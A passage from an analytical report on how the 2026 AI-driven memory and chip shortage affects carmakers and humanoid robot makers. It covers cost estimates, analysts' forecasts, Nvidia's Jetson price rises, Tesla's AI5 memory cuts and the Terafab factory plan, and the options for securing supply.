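| Combustion car with basic Level 2 driver assistance | 2,000–3,000 yuan ($300–450) |
| Electric car with some advanced driver assistance and a better cockpit | 4,000–8,000 yuan ($600–1,200) |
| Car with a top Qualcomm cockpit chip and advanced driver assistance | 10,000–20,000 yuan ($1,500–3,000) |
| Car with the highest specification of both | 20,000–25,000 yuan ($3,000–3,750) |

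Chinese carmakers have little profit to cover the extra cost. Their margin on building complete vehicles fell to 1.5% in the first half of 2026, and the average electric or hybrid car sold for 154,000 yuan in October. At that margin and price, a carmaker would earn about 2,300 yuan per car, which is less than the extra cost for all but the simplest models in the table.

The Chinese electric carmaker NIO's cost per car was about 14,000 yuan higher in the second quarter of 2026 than at the end of 2025, and its founder, William Li, attributed about 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) of that to memory, 张 reports. Bouchaud and S wrote that a premium car contained more than $150 worth of DRAM in 2025 and expected prices to rise by 70 to 100% in 2026, which implies an extra cost of a little over $100 to $150. NIO's cars carry a lot of memory, and Li's figure may include flash, but the forecast was still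 far too low for cars like these.

General Motors has coped better. In October it estimated that commodities, logistics and chips would cost it about $2 billion more in 2026, at the top of its earlier range, according to KSL's *GM shares sink as automaker signals rising cost pressures*. EconoTimes' *GM Expects $2 Billion in Commodity Inflation* (2026) confirms that the sum includes DRAM, but GM did not say how much was due to memory. Its chief financial officer blamed steel, aluminum and logistics for the latest increases. Core profit still rose 22% to $4.1 billion in the third quarter, mostly because the company sold more large pickup trucks.

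Counterpoint Research argues that memory is such a small part of a car's cost that even a 300% rise in DRAM prices would not have a huge effect. That may be true of a pickup truck or a basic hatchback, but it is much less true of a car with an advanced driving computer.

### Dearer cars or delayed ones

Analysts made quite different predictions about how the memory shortage would affect car production. In early 2026, CarExpert reported two of the more pessimistic ones, from the bank UBS and from Matthew Beecham of S&P Global. The table compares these and the forecasts by Bouchaud and S with events up to early December 2026.

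| Forecast | Made by | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Car DRAM prices rise 70–100% in 2026 | Bouchaud and S | Probably too low |
| No effect on car production in 2026–27, apart from isolated disruption | Bouchaud and S | Right so far |
| Disruption to car supply chains as early as the second quarter of 2026 | UBS | Higher prices and rationing, but stable production |
| Panic buying and production disruptions across the industry | Beecham | No industry-wide stoppages |
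| Older types of car DRAM run out from 2028, whatever buyers pay | Bouchaud and S | Too early to tell |

The price forecast looks low because older types of car memory already cost about 70% more in January than a year earlier, according to S&P Global, and general DRAM contract prices jumped again in the spring. Car memory prices may not have followed the general market exactly. S&P Global expected prices for the older types to rise significantly again by early 2027.

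Beecham and Bouchaud work for the same company, and their forecasts may differ less than they seem to. Bouchaud and S also warned that panic buying could cause isolated stoppages.

The evidence suggests that production held up in the first half of the year. Huang reported stable output, and S&P Global wrote in May that the shortage was "not a volume crisis yet". Just Auto reported that Honda's winter stoppages came from the Nexperia dispute rather than a lack of memory.

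The evidence for the second half is indirect. Chinese retail car sales were 27% lower in October than a year earlier, and 22% lower over the first ten months. Weak demand is a better explanation than a lack of chips, which would have left dealers with too few cars and let them charge more, as they did in 2021. Instead, prices have stayed low, and carmakers complain that they cannot pass on their costs. XPeng, whose cars need a lot of memory, reported record revenue and a loss of 870 million yuan for the third quarter.

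Some companies may still have lost production. Huang (2026), in *AI demand-driven memory crunch leaves smart cars exposed*, reported in July that Chinese carmakers faced sharper shortages than others because they were adopting smart cars so quickly. 张 adds that small carmakers get low priority and have to buy at high prices on the spot market, where chips are sold for immediate delivery. GM and Ford have more protection because of long-term supply agreements. GM signed one with Micron in July, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Micron and GM strike long-term memory supply deal for vehicles*, and Counterpoint Research lists a similar one with Ford.

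So cars have mostly become more expensive to make, and there is little sign that memory has delayed them. But the extra cost is highest for cars that can do more of the driving, and it has begun to affect what buyers are offered. *AI memory shortage is now increasing the price of cars* (Morales, 2026) reports that BYD raised the price of its driver-assistance option by 20% in July. 张 writes that other carmakers now charge extra for advanced driver assistance, which used to be standard.

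According to S&P Global, carmakers might cut back on automated driving because basic driver-assistance features are harder to remove. Regulators require many of those features, particularly in Europe, and others count toward safety ratings. Carmakers that cut back on automated driving would lose future income from software upgrades and subscriptions. They may also collect less driving data if fewer customers buy the feature, which could slow the improvement of their driving models.

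A worse shortage could also have the opposite effect. S&P Global expects that carmakers would then use memory in expensive models, which earn more per car, and build fewer small ones. Cars with driving computers would get memory first. This is more likely where buyers will pay for expensive models, as GM's truck customers do, than in China, where carmakers are in a price war.

### The end of DDR4 and LPDDR4

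The greatest risk of delays comes from older types of DRAM, DDR4 and LPDDR4. Memory makers are moving to newer generations, but many cars still depend on older ones because carmakers chose their electronics years ago. Bouchaud and S forecast that all ten of the most common cockpit designs in 2028, and eight of the ten most common driver-assistance designs, will use DDR4 or LPDDR4.

A carmaker cannot put newer memory in an existing design unless the processor supports it and the new combination is retested for use in cars. Bouchaud and S thought two years was enough to switch if everyone started immediately. A carmaker that missed the deadline could not get the older memory by paying more, because nobody would be making it.

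The three big memory makers have different plans. Samsung stopped taking orders for phone-grade LPDDR4 in April 2026 and reportedly plans to make the car version until early 2027, though it may extend that date. SK Hynix has extended DDR4 production through 2026 and has announced nothing for cars after that. Counterpoint Research reports that Micron has invested more than $2 billion in its factory in Manassas, Virginia, to quadruple DDR4 output for carmakers and other customers who need the same part for many years. Production began in May, and Micron expected its output to pass customers' tests by the end of 2026.

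Micron's decision makes it less likely that older memory will disappear in 2028. It also leaves carmakers dependent on one large supplier, unless Chinese makers fill the gap (see "Ways out of the shortage"). Micron expects memory in general to remain scarce beyond 2027, and the investment bank CLSA expects supply to stay tight until 2028.

Carmakers that switch to LPDDR5 or LPDDR5X still have to compete for supply, because AI servers use those types too. Counterpoint Research says AI customers get priority on the newest production lines. But S&P Global finds that carmakers who switched early are less exposed to shortages, because memory makers are putting their new investment into these types. New fabs will eventually relieve the shortage, which makes it easier to manage than the end of production of older memory.

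A lack of LPDDR4 would mainly delay cars with older cockpit and driver-assistance systems. The most capable driving computers, including those of XPeng, NIO and Li Auto, already use LPDDR5X.

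## How much chip supply robots need

Robots use the same kinds of advanced logic and low-power memory as AI servers, but companies still build few robots. Even a much larger robot industry might use only a small part of the world's chips. Small buyers can still run short if suppliers serve others first. Since early 2026, robot makers have faced higher prices and discontinued parts.

### How many humanoids companies ship

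The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), and Counterpoint Research put the number installed that year at 16,000 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). The Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000, while Tesla and the American startup Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most.

Humanoid robot shipments nearly quadrupled in the first half of 2026, though estimates of the total vary widely. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, and Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. IDC's figures, in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), imply about 24,500. A Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese makers alone had shipped over 30,000, according to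 ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The totals may differ because the counters disagree about whether a two-armed robot on wheels is a humanoid, or whether to include robots a company builds for its own use.

Most of these robots do not yet do industrial work. Entertainment, research, education and training-data collection accounted for more than 60% of Counterpoint's total, manufacturing for 13% and warehouses for 5%, according to 凤凰网科技's *2026上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300% 前五均为中国厂商* (2026). AgiBot shipped about 9,700 robots and Unitree over 7,000, while UBTech, which sells mainly to factories, ranked fourth with about 1,000. UBTech has raised its 2026 shipment target for its Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000.

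Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, and Smart Analytics Global expects nearly 60,000. IDC (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 a year by 2030. Morgan Stanley forecasts 446,000 in China alone by 2030, not counting prototypes and robots that makers keep for themselves (reported in Global Times, 2026). Omdia expects annual shipments to pass one million in the early 2030s and reach nearly 2.6 million by 2035 (reported in Gizmochina, 2026).

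These forecasts could be too low, since Morgan Stanley has raised its own several times. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, expects robots to outnumber people eventually, although *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) still described Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, as "ahead of mass production". One million robots a year is a reasonable guess for the early 2030s. One hundred million a year would be almost 40 times Omdia's figure for 2035 and more than the world's annual car production.

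### Memory for a million robots

The amount of memory in a robot's on-board computer varies even more than the shipment counts. Tesla currently plans 96 gigabytes (768 gigabits) for AI5, the chip that will run Optimus, which is six to eight times as much as a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra phone has. If each robot carries one such computer, a million robots would need 768 million gigabits of DRAM. That is 0.19% of total DRAM demand in 2026, which the previous section put at about 396,000 million gigabits.

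The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of memory. The last column shows how many robots could get their memory from the DRAM wafer capacity used to make the 288 gigabytes of HBM in one Rubin accelerator. This assumes that a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM.

| Memory per robot | Basis | 1 million robots, share of 2026 DRAM demand | 100 million robots | Robots per Rubin |
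|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 GB | Average implied by Counterpoint's figures for 2026 | 0.04% | 4% | 41–55 |
| 72 GB | Tesla's lowest announced figure for AI5 | 0.15% | 15% | 12–16 |
| 96 GB | Tesla's current plan for AI5 | 0.19% | 19% | 9–12 |
| 128 GB | Nvidia's Jetson Thor | 0.26% | 26% | 7–9 |
| 200 GB | Micron's forecast for humanoids | 0.40% | 40% | 4–6 |

The first row comes from 박 (2026), *메모리 부족에 옵티머스 '다이어트'…AI6 D램 216→144GB*, which reports Counterpoint's forecast that humanoids' computers will need about 8,300 terabits of DRAM in 2026 and 172,000 in 2030. Divided among 50,000 robots, the 2026 figure is about 21 gigabytes each, so most robots sold today are much simpler than the one Tesla is planning.

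At the other end, Micron's finance chief told analysts that a humanoid would need more than 200 gigabytes of DRAM, according to IT之家's *马斯克：为推进Optimus机器人量产，特斯拉AI5芯片内存用量砍半* (2026). PC Gamer reported that Micron has also said humanoids will need a computer to rival that of a high-end self-driving car. Micron sells memory and gains if investors believe this, but the figure isn't far-fetched, since Jetson Thor already has 128 gigabytes.

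Counterpoint expects humanoids to use 8,300 terabits of memory in 2026. That would fill about 675 of Nvidia's Vera processors, which use the same type of memory as many robots, and 675 processors are enough for about 19 of Nvidia's standard server racks. Memory makers could therefore supply every humanoid maker in the world with little effect on their data-center customers.

Even the 2.6 million robots that Omdia forecasts for 2035, with 200 gigabytes each, would need only about 1% of world DRAM demand in 2026, and supply should be much larger by then. Robots would become a major buyer only at around 100 million a year. At 96 gigabytes each, they would need about seven times as much DRAM as all the cars built in a year, even on the previous section's generous assumption of 16 gigabytes per car. Musk's vision looks impossible at present. One X user, whose post IT之家 reproduces, calculated that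 ten billion robots with 200 gigabytes each would need two trillion gigabytes, which would take 44 years to make at the world's current output of about 45 billion gigabytes a year.

### Processors and simpler chips

Tesla's AI5 chip also offers a way to estimate how many logic wafers robots need. Musk said in 2025 that the design would fit in half a reticle, according to Tom's Hardware. A reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and half of one is about 430 square millimeters. By the formula used earlier for Rubin, a 300 mm wafer has room for about 130 dies of that size. If 75% of them work, each wafer yields about 100 chips, so a million robots with one chip each would need about 10,000 wafers.

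The 75% yield is an assumption. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, the earlier defect formula gives a yield of 65%, and a million robots would need about 11,600 wafers. At 0.2 defects, the yield falls to 42%, and they would need nearly 18,000. Tesla might also put two chips in each robot, which would double the wafers and memory needed.

A million robots would need 10,000 wafers, which TSMC could make in about two days on its N3 lines at the capacity TechNode reported for the second quarter of 2026. That is just over 2% of the N3 wafers that Chiam and colleagues expected phone makers to use in the year. A hundred million robots would need a million wafers, about half of a year's N3 output, so no foundry could supply them without building several new fabs.

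The logic wafers for a million robots could instead make about 64,000 of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, if each wafer yields 6.4, as Chiam and colleagues' estimate implies. At 96 gigabytes per robot, the memory wafers could supply high-bandwidth memory for 83,000 to 111,000 Rubins. Amazon is due to install two million Nvidia chips. If most of them are Rubins, giving up about a twentieth of the two million would free enough advanced capacity for a million robots.

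Robots' demand for simpler chips is harder to estimate. If a humanoid contains as many semiconductor devices as a typical car, about 900, a million humanoids would need a little over 1% as many as the car industry, since carmakers build about 80 million vehicles a year.

These sums leave out the data-center chips that companies use to train the robots' AI models. A robot maker may well need more of these chips than on-board computers while developing its first product, and it has to compete directly with AI labs for them.

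### Discontinued modules and higher prices for Nvidia's Jetson

Many robot makers buy Nvidia's Jetson modules instead of designing a chip. In April 2026 Connect Tech, which builds products around these modules, told customers that Nvidia was ending sales of four older families (TX2 NX, TX2i, AGX Xavier and Xavier NX) sooner than planned. According to CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices*, Connect Tech attributed the decision to the scarcity and price of LPDDR4, an older type of memory that many cars also depend on.

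Customers had until July 1, 2026 to place their last orders, and Connect Tech will ship the last modules by July 15, 2027. Customers could not cancel new orders or return the modules. A company with a robot built around one of these modules therefore had to guess how many it would ever need and commit to buying that many. If it guessed too low, it will have to redesign the robot around a newer module and test it again.

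Nvidia had released all four families by 2021, so makers of new humanoids probably lost little. Companies that have sold the same warehouse robot or drone for years are affected more. This is the clearest case of a memory shortage removing a robot part from sale, because a customer that missed the deadline may be unable to buy modules at any price.

In July Nvidia raised the prices of its whole Jetson range by 33% to 101%, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*. Nvidia gave no reason, but industry observers suspected that memory costs were the cause. Several of its developer kits were unavailable in the United States at the time. The table compares some of the price rises with the amount of memory in each module.

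| Module | Memory | Old price | New price | Rise per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson T5000 (Thor) | 128 GB | $2,999 | $4,999 | $16 |
| AGX Orin | 64 GB | $1,599 | $2,999 | $22 |
| AGX Orin | 32 GB | $899 | $1,799 | $28 |
| Orin NX | 16 GB | $599 | $999 | $25 |
| Orin NX | 8 GB | $399 | $649 | $31 |
| Orin Nano | 8 GB | $299 | $399 | $13 |
| Orin Nano | 4 GB | $199 | $349 | $38 |

Nvidia raised the price of the 4-gigabyte Orin Nano by $150 and the 8-gigabyte version by only $100. If it had simply passed on the cost of memory, the rise per gigabyte would be roughly the same for modules of the same generation. Memory costs are a likely reason for raising prices at all, given the rise in DRAM contract prices in the spring, but they don't explain the size of each increase. Nvidia may also have been testing what customers would pay or steering them toward particular modules.

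Makers of expensive humanoids can bear the higher module price. Smart Analytics Global expects the industry to earn about $1.6 billion from nearly 60,000 robots in 2026, or about $27,000 each. The top Thor module now costs about 19% of that average, up from 11%. Many robots use cheaper modules, and their makers can absorb the increase or raise prices slightly.

Students, hobbyists and small companies are less able to afford higher prices. In a discussion on the Open Robotics forum, *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*, developers compared alternatives that run ROS, a widely used set of open-source robot software. They suggested small PCs with Intel or AMD processors, boards from Qualcomm, and Chinese chips such as Rockchip's RK3588, which comes on boards with 8 gigabytes of memory for around $200. One suggested connecting a cheap desktop graphics card to a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist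 computer.

Several of the developers still preferred Jetson. Much robotics software depends on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and rewriting it for another make of chip can cost more than the rise in Jetson's price. One developer's team had moved lighter work, such as simple image processing, to small PCs but kept Jetson for the rest. The developer said a price rise is easy to afford for one robot but much harder for two hundred. A handful of forum posts cannot show what the industry did, but they suggest that developers have alternatives to Jetson for simple robots and few for robots that run large AI models.

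Humanoid shipments still nearly quadrupled while memory makers were rationing DRAM. Robot makers may have bought their computers before prices rose, and the July price increase came too late to affect the first half of the year. Shipments in the second half will be a better test of whether shortages and higher prices slow the industry's growth.

### Who makes Tesla's AI5

Tesla's AI5 chip is the best-documented case of a shortage changing a robot's design. It succeeds AI4, the computer in Tesla's current cars, and Musk says one AI5 has five times the computing power of two AI4 chips (TechRadar, *Elon Musk reveals Tesla's powerful new AI5 chip*). Tesla renamed AI5 to SI5 in November (Tom's Hardware, *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding*).

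TSMC will also make a version of AI5, alongside Samsung's 2 nm version. In November 2025 TrendForce cited a Korean report that TSMC would use N3E, and Musk has said that TSMC would build its version in Arizona. Tesla designed AI4 largely by itself, but *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tesla has given AI5's physical design and manufacturing to Global Unichip (GUC), a Taiwanese design company. TSMC owns about 35% of GUC and makes all of GUC's chips.

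The chip was late before the N3 shortage could have affected it. Tesla first planned mass production for 2026, but by November 2025 Musk expected only samples and small numbers in 2026, with full production in 2027. Engineers did not finish the design until April 2026. A complex chip usually takes about a year to go from finished design to mass production, so Tesla would have missed its original date even with more wafers from TSMC.

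### Why Optimus gets AI5 before Tesla's cars

In the same month, Musk told investors that AI5 was "not immediately needed in the car", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Shifts AI5 Focus to Optimus and Data Centres* (2026). He said that AI4 was good enough for unsupervised driving, and that AI5 would go to Optimus and the data centers that train Tesla's models. Tesla would instead upgrade AI4, doubling its memory from 16 to 32 gigabytes per chip, or 64 gigabytes per car, Electrek (2026) reported. Cars would eventually move to AI5, once AI4 was so old that its factory stayed open only to make it. Musk repeated on November 22 that Optimus would come first.

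Musk's explanation is plausible because Tesla's cars already have a working computer, while Optimus needs a new one. Optimus is also easier to supply when chips are scarce, because it would need far fewer wafers than the cars. Tesla sells about 1.6 million cars a year, each with two AI4 chips. If each used two AI5 chips instead, Tesla would need about 32,000 wafers a year, compared with 500 for 50,000 robots.

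### Halving the memory, then restoring some of it

On October 1, 2026, Musk announced on X that Tesla would cut the planned LPDDR5 memory of each AI5 chip from 144 gigabytes to 72, and the memory of AI6, the next generation, from 216 gigabytes to 144. He was replying to the post about ten billion robots, and his reasons were to get enough memory for Optimus production and to lower its cost.

A day later he raised AI5's memory to 96 gigabytes, as cnBeta's *马斯克先将特斯拉AI5芯片内存砍半 随后又上调至96GB* (2026) reports. Tesla would otherwise have been the only company buying the lowest-density version of LPDDR5, and in a shortage a supplier has little reason to keep making a part for one customer. A sample of AI5 that Musk had shown earlier carried 12 memory packages, according to Tom's Hardware. If the final version keeps 12, each would hold 12 gigabytes under the original plan, 6 after the first cut and 8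 after the correction.

The cut lets Tesla build 50% more robots with the same amount of memory. Musk expects it to have a negligible effect on Optimus because bandwidth, or how fast the chip can read its memory, limits performance more than capacity does. Bandwidth depends largely on the number of connections to the memory, which Tesla has not reduced.

A simple example supports Musk. A chip usually reads all of an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory each time the model produces an output. If the chip can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, a model that fills 144 gigabytes can produce about seven outputs a second, and one that fills 72 can produce about 14. A robot that has to react quickly needs a much smaller model than either, so some of the original memory might have gone unused. But some models read only part of their weights at each step, and a robot may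 keep several models in memory at once. Nobody can check Musk's prediction until Tesla builds the robots.

Tesla is cutting memory in its cars too. According to TrendForce, cited by 박 (2026) in *메모리 너무 비싸"…테슬라, AI6 이어 AI4.5도 용량 25% 축소설*, Musk said in November that AI4.5, apparently the upgrade he had described in April, would have 24 gigabytes instead of 32 because memory was too expensive. Memory prices had doubled the cost of making the existing AI4. Musk blamed only price for the cut to the car chip, but for Optimus he also mentioned how much memory Tesla could get.

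A million robots with 144 gigabytes each would need about 0.3% of the world's DRAM, yet Tesla, with a car company's budget, expected trouble getting enough. This fits the pattern in the allocation section, where a small buyer can go short even though the supplier could easily serve it. An industry source told 박 that memory makers were concentrating on server products, and that robot and car companies were seeking long-term agreements to secure supply. Still, Tesla responded by changing the specification and has not announced a memory-related delay to Optimus.

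### The report that AI5 will reach cars only in 2028

In late November 2026 the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, cited by TrendForce, reported that Tesla's cars might not get the AI5 chip in large numbers until 2028. Faisal and 财联社's *特斯拉AI5芯片难在明年量产？* (2026) relay similar accounts. TSMC has given GUC many more N3 wafers for 2027, but not enough to supply all of GUC's customers. GUC is expected to put Google's server processors and Microsoft's own chips first because cloud companies order more steadily and bring higher margins. The small share left for AI5 would go to Tesla's Optimus robots. 财联社 goes further, saying that AI5 is unlikely to enter mass production at all in 2027.

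These accounts come from unnamed people in the supply chain, probably the same ones, and neither Tesla nor GUC responded to questions about them. The accounts agree with other evidence that N3 is full and with Musk's order of priorities. 财联社 also reports that TSMC allocates capacity based on a buyer's credit, prepayments and finances, regardless of whether TSMC owns a stake in the buyer.

If the report is right, Tesla's supply is rationed twice, because TSMC divides its wafers among customers and GUC then divides its share among its own customers. Samsung's version could shorten the delay, and Musk wants Tesla to have its own chip factory, called Terafab (see "Ways out of the shortage").

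The shortage would then favor data centers over Tesla, as the claim about allocation predicts. But Tesla would choose which of its physical products waits, and it has put the robot ahead of the car. Musk made that choice in April, months before the reports about GUC, so the shortage may only be delaying a change that Tesla was in no hurry to make.

The delay matters for driving only if AI4 isn't good enough. Musk made the same promise about its predecessor, HW3, but admitted in January 2025 that Tesla would have to replace it for customers who had bought its self-driving software. If AI4 also falls short, a shortage of N3 wafers in 2027 could hold back Tesla's driving ability as well as its next computer.

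## Ways out of the shortage

A company at the back of the queue for chips can build its own chip factory, reserve supply years ahead, buy from suppliers that AI companies use less, or ask a government to help it get chips sooner. These options vary widely in cost and speed, and most are open only to large companies.

### Building a factory

Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla Needs to Build Its Own Factory to Make Chips* (2026) reported that Musk told investors in January 2026 that Tesla would have to build "a very big fab" for logic, memory and packaging. He expected chips to become a constraint in three or four years. In March he launched the factory project, Terafab, as a joint venture with his rocket company SpaceX, which had just bought his AI company xAI. According to Electrek's *Tesla and SpaceX announce $25B ‘Terafab’ chip factory*, he said that Samsung, TSMC and Micron would expand only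 as fast as they were comfortable with, which was much too slow for him.

Terafab would start at 100,000 wafers a month and grow to a million, about 70% of what TSMC makes today. *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas* (Carlson and Grush, 2026) reports a goal of making enough chips each year to draw 100 to 200 gigawatts on Earth and a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) in data centers in space. One type of chip would go into cars and Optimus robots, and another into satellites.

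On Tesla's July earnings call (Tesla, 2026), Musk said that without Terafab the company would not have enough AI chips to scale up Optimus. He hoped to build a million of the third version a year and ten million of the fourth. By the previous section's estimates, ten million robots would need about 100,000 logic wafers, or 5% of TSMC's yearly N3 output, and 1.9% of the world's DRAM. If each robot's computer drew 130 watts, like Nvidia's Jetson Thor, together they would draw 1.3 gigawatts. That is about 1% of Terafab's lower figure for Earth alone, so robots do not explain its size. Existing factories could supply the robots if their owners chose to, but they may not, since cloud companies will reportedly get N3 wafers ahead of Tesla.

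Analysts doubt that anyone could build the full project. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab* cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that a terawatt of AI chips a year would take 142 to 358 fabs and about $5 trillion. Tom's Hardware considered some of Bernstein's assumptions rough, but its own total was still well over $4 trillion. It calculated that the logic fabs would need 12,600 lithography machines. ASML shipped 179 of the relevant types in 2025, and at that rate it would need about 70 years to supply them.

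A much smaller Terafab could still supply Tesla's robots. In August the companies announced a first stage costing $16.8 billion in Grimes County, Texas. It is expected to use 14A, a new Intel process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. A fab that makes 20,000 advanced wafers a month costs around $30 billion, so $16.8 billion would pay for about 11,000 a month. At the 75% yield assumed earlier, these would provide some 13 million chips the size of AI5 a year, and more than four million if only a quarter of the chips worked. The real number would be lower, because the site is also meant to make memory and do its own packaging. The cost is also uncertain, because SpaceX put the initial investment at $55 billion when it filed to sell shares, according to Live in the Future's *Tesla Promised 100 GWh of Batteries by 2023* (2026).

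The dates are harder to believe. Tesla is building a research fab in Austin, and SpaceX will build the first part of the large fab, according to Musk's remarks in the newsletter Semicon Alpha. EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas* reports that construction in Austin began in April. Three months later, Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) described the Austin fab as "still in its early stages". In October Musk said Tesla would begin installing equipment in the first half of 2027, according to Eastmoney's *马斯克：Terafab自研芯片工厂项目进展迅速* (2026).

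Cherney (2026), in *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*, reports a target of May or June 2027 for the first test chip and the third or fourth quarter of 2028 for volume production. Musk put "big error bars" on the schedule. When an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, Musk thanked ASML for speeding up deliveries but did not answer directly.

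Electrek says a 2 nm fab takes about 38 months to build in the United States. If Terafab takes that long from the August announcement, it would be ready in October 2029, about a year after Musk's target. TSMC's second Arizona fab will have taken nearly five years from announcement to production.

Tom's Hardware argued in March that Terafab could not make chips with its own process before the 2030s, because a new process takes at least five years to develop. Intel joined the project in April, which weakened this objection because Terafab could use a process that Intel has already developed. But Intel has not yet used its 14A process for volume production, and the companies have not explained how they will work together.

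Musk's record is another reason for doubt. Jon Peddie Research's *Tesla SpaceX bet big on Terafab* cites a New York Times analysis of more than 600 of his predictions and commitments that found he had delivered fewer than one in five as promised. Tesla's battery plans are a close precedent. In 2020 Musk promised factories that could make 3,000 gigawatt-hours of cells a year by 2030. Tesla's July 2026 update lists just over 40 gigawatt-hours of capacity for these cells in Texas, a little over 1% of the 2030 target.

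Terafab may also add less to the world's chip supply than its size suggests. TSMC already describes chipmaking equipment as scarce, and until equipment makers catch up, supplying Terafab sooner means supplying other chipmakers later. Because Terafab will serve only Musk's companies, Tesla would have a more secure chip supply, while other robot makers might have to wait longer.

### Reserving supply

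Contracts are much cheaper than factories. After the 2021 shortage, carmakers began to deal directly with foundries. In November 2021 Ford and the American foundry GlobalFoundries announced a non-binding plan to increase Ford's supply. A month later BMW signed an agreement with GlobalFoundries and the German chip designer Inova for several million chips a year, starting with controllers for interior lighting. In February 2023 GlobalFoundries agreed to set aside capacity in New York State for General Motors' chip suppliers.

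Those agreements cover older types of chip, so they don't help a carmaker that is short of memory. GM signed its memory agreement with Micron only in July 2026, and Ford has a similar one. That month, Huang (2026) reported in *AI memory squeeze pushes automakers to shield supply chains* that carmakers were hedging their supply and reconsidering how they buy chips.

Tesla has reserved both logic and memory chips. On the July call, a Tesla executive said Samsung's new fab in Texas would be devoted largely to Tesla's future projects. Musk thanked Micron for giving Tesla a "very significant allocation on reasonable terms" and said Micron had faced tough decisions about whom to supply. Less than three months later, he cut the memory planned for each AI5 chip, partly to get enough for Optimus. Micron's allocation may have been smaller than Tesla needed, or Musk may have wanted to spread it over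 more robots. Either way, Tesla had to economize on memory despite its budget and a contract with one of the three big memory makers.

A company can sign a contract within months, but only for capacity that nobody else has reserved. By November 2026 the three big memory makers had already allocated most of their 2027 output, so a buyer who starts negotiating now is probably negotiating for 2028 output.

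Small robot makers are poorly placed to use this route. A startup building 5,000 humanoids a year would need about 4.5 million chips if each robot had as many as a car. BMW's agreement covered a similar number, but of only a few types. The startup would need small quantities of many types from many suppliers, few of which would find it worthwhile to reserve capacity for it. It could instead rely on the contracts of a larger company, such as a distributor or Nvidia.

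### Buying from China

China's CXMT, the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, makes LPDDR5X, the type of memory used in new driving and robot computers. YMTC, also Chinese, specializes in flash storage. Apple has been negotiating to buy from both. The Next Web's *The chip industry has a warning for Trump* (2026) reports that Apple was lobbying the US government for permission, because the Pentagon has blacklisted both companies.

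Senators from both parties objected in a July letter, whose signers included the Democrats Andy Kim and Jeanne Shaheen and the Republicans Mike Crapo and Pete Ricketts (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The Pentagon's list mainly restricts what the military can buy, but starting in December 2027, an act of Congress will also bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain CXMT, YMTC or SMIC chips. A US robot maker that wants government customers therefore has a strong reason to avoid Chinese memory, even if it is available sooner.

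Chinese companies can buy from CXMT freely, but Chinese carmakers still faced sharper memory shortages than other carmakers in the summer of 2026. CXMT's memory is also unlikely to be much cheaper, because the company has little reason to sell below the world price when it can sell everything it makes.

US export controls also limit how much memory Chinese carmakers and robot makers can get. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of equipment for making advanced DRAM, which slows CXMT's expansion. In December 2024 it also restricted HBM exports to China. Chinese makers of AI accelerators now need a domestic source, and CXMT has been developing HBM for them. Wafers that CXMT moves to HBM cannot be used to make memory for cars and robots, so Chinese buyers may face the same competition from data centers as buyers elsewhere.

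Something similar happens with processors. ASML cannot sell extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, which keeps SMIC at about 7 nm. Huawei's AI accelerators use the same advanced SMIC lines that a Chinese driving chip would need. US rules let Chinese carmakers use foreign foundries instead, within limits. Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that advanced chips ordered by Chinese companies are restricted AI chips unless there is evidence otherwise, such as confirmation from an approved packaging firm that a chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The rule allows smaller on-board chips but blocks large accelerators such as Nvidia's Rubin, which has 336 billion transistors.

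Chinese robot makers also depend on foreign fabs for their main computers. Several Chinese humanoids, including versions of Unitree's G1, use Nvidia's Jetson modules. Samsung manufactures the RK3588, a cheaper alternative designed by the Chinese company Rockchip.

China's advantage is in simple chips. SMIC, Hua Hong and other Chinese foundries have built a lot of mature-node capacity, and Chinese power-chip makers were fighting price wars until recently. A robot maker in Shenzhen can probably find a substitute motor driver faster than a competitor in Stuttgart. Foreign companies can buy these chips too, but a carmaker has to test any substitute, which can take months. The US government announced in December 2025 that it would raise tariffs on Chinese chips from June 2027.

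China has also used export controls. In October 2025 it banned exports from Nexperia's Dongguan plant, which cut off foreign carmakers but let the plant keep selling inside China. Nexperia's Dutch headquarters then stopped sending the plant wafers, which put supplies to Chinese customers at risk too.

Chinese robot makers are therefore less exposed to a shortage of older chips, but about as exposed as anyone else to a memory shortage. They also depend on foreign foundries for their best computers. They have still shipped most of the world's humanoids, but most of those robots are simple, and the shortage would affect Chinese makers more if they moved to computers like Tesla's.

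### Asking for government priority

In June 2026 nine US trade groups asked the Treasury and Commerce secretaries to act on the memory shortage, warning of risks to the production of cars and other goods (NCTA, *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage*, 2026). They included groups for carmakers, retailers, telecom companies and makers of medical devices, but none for robot makers.

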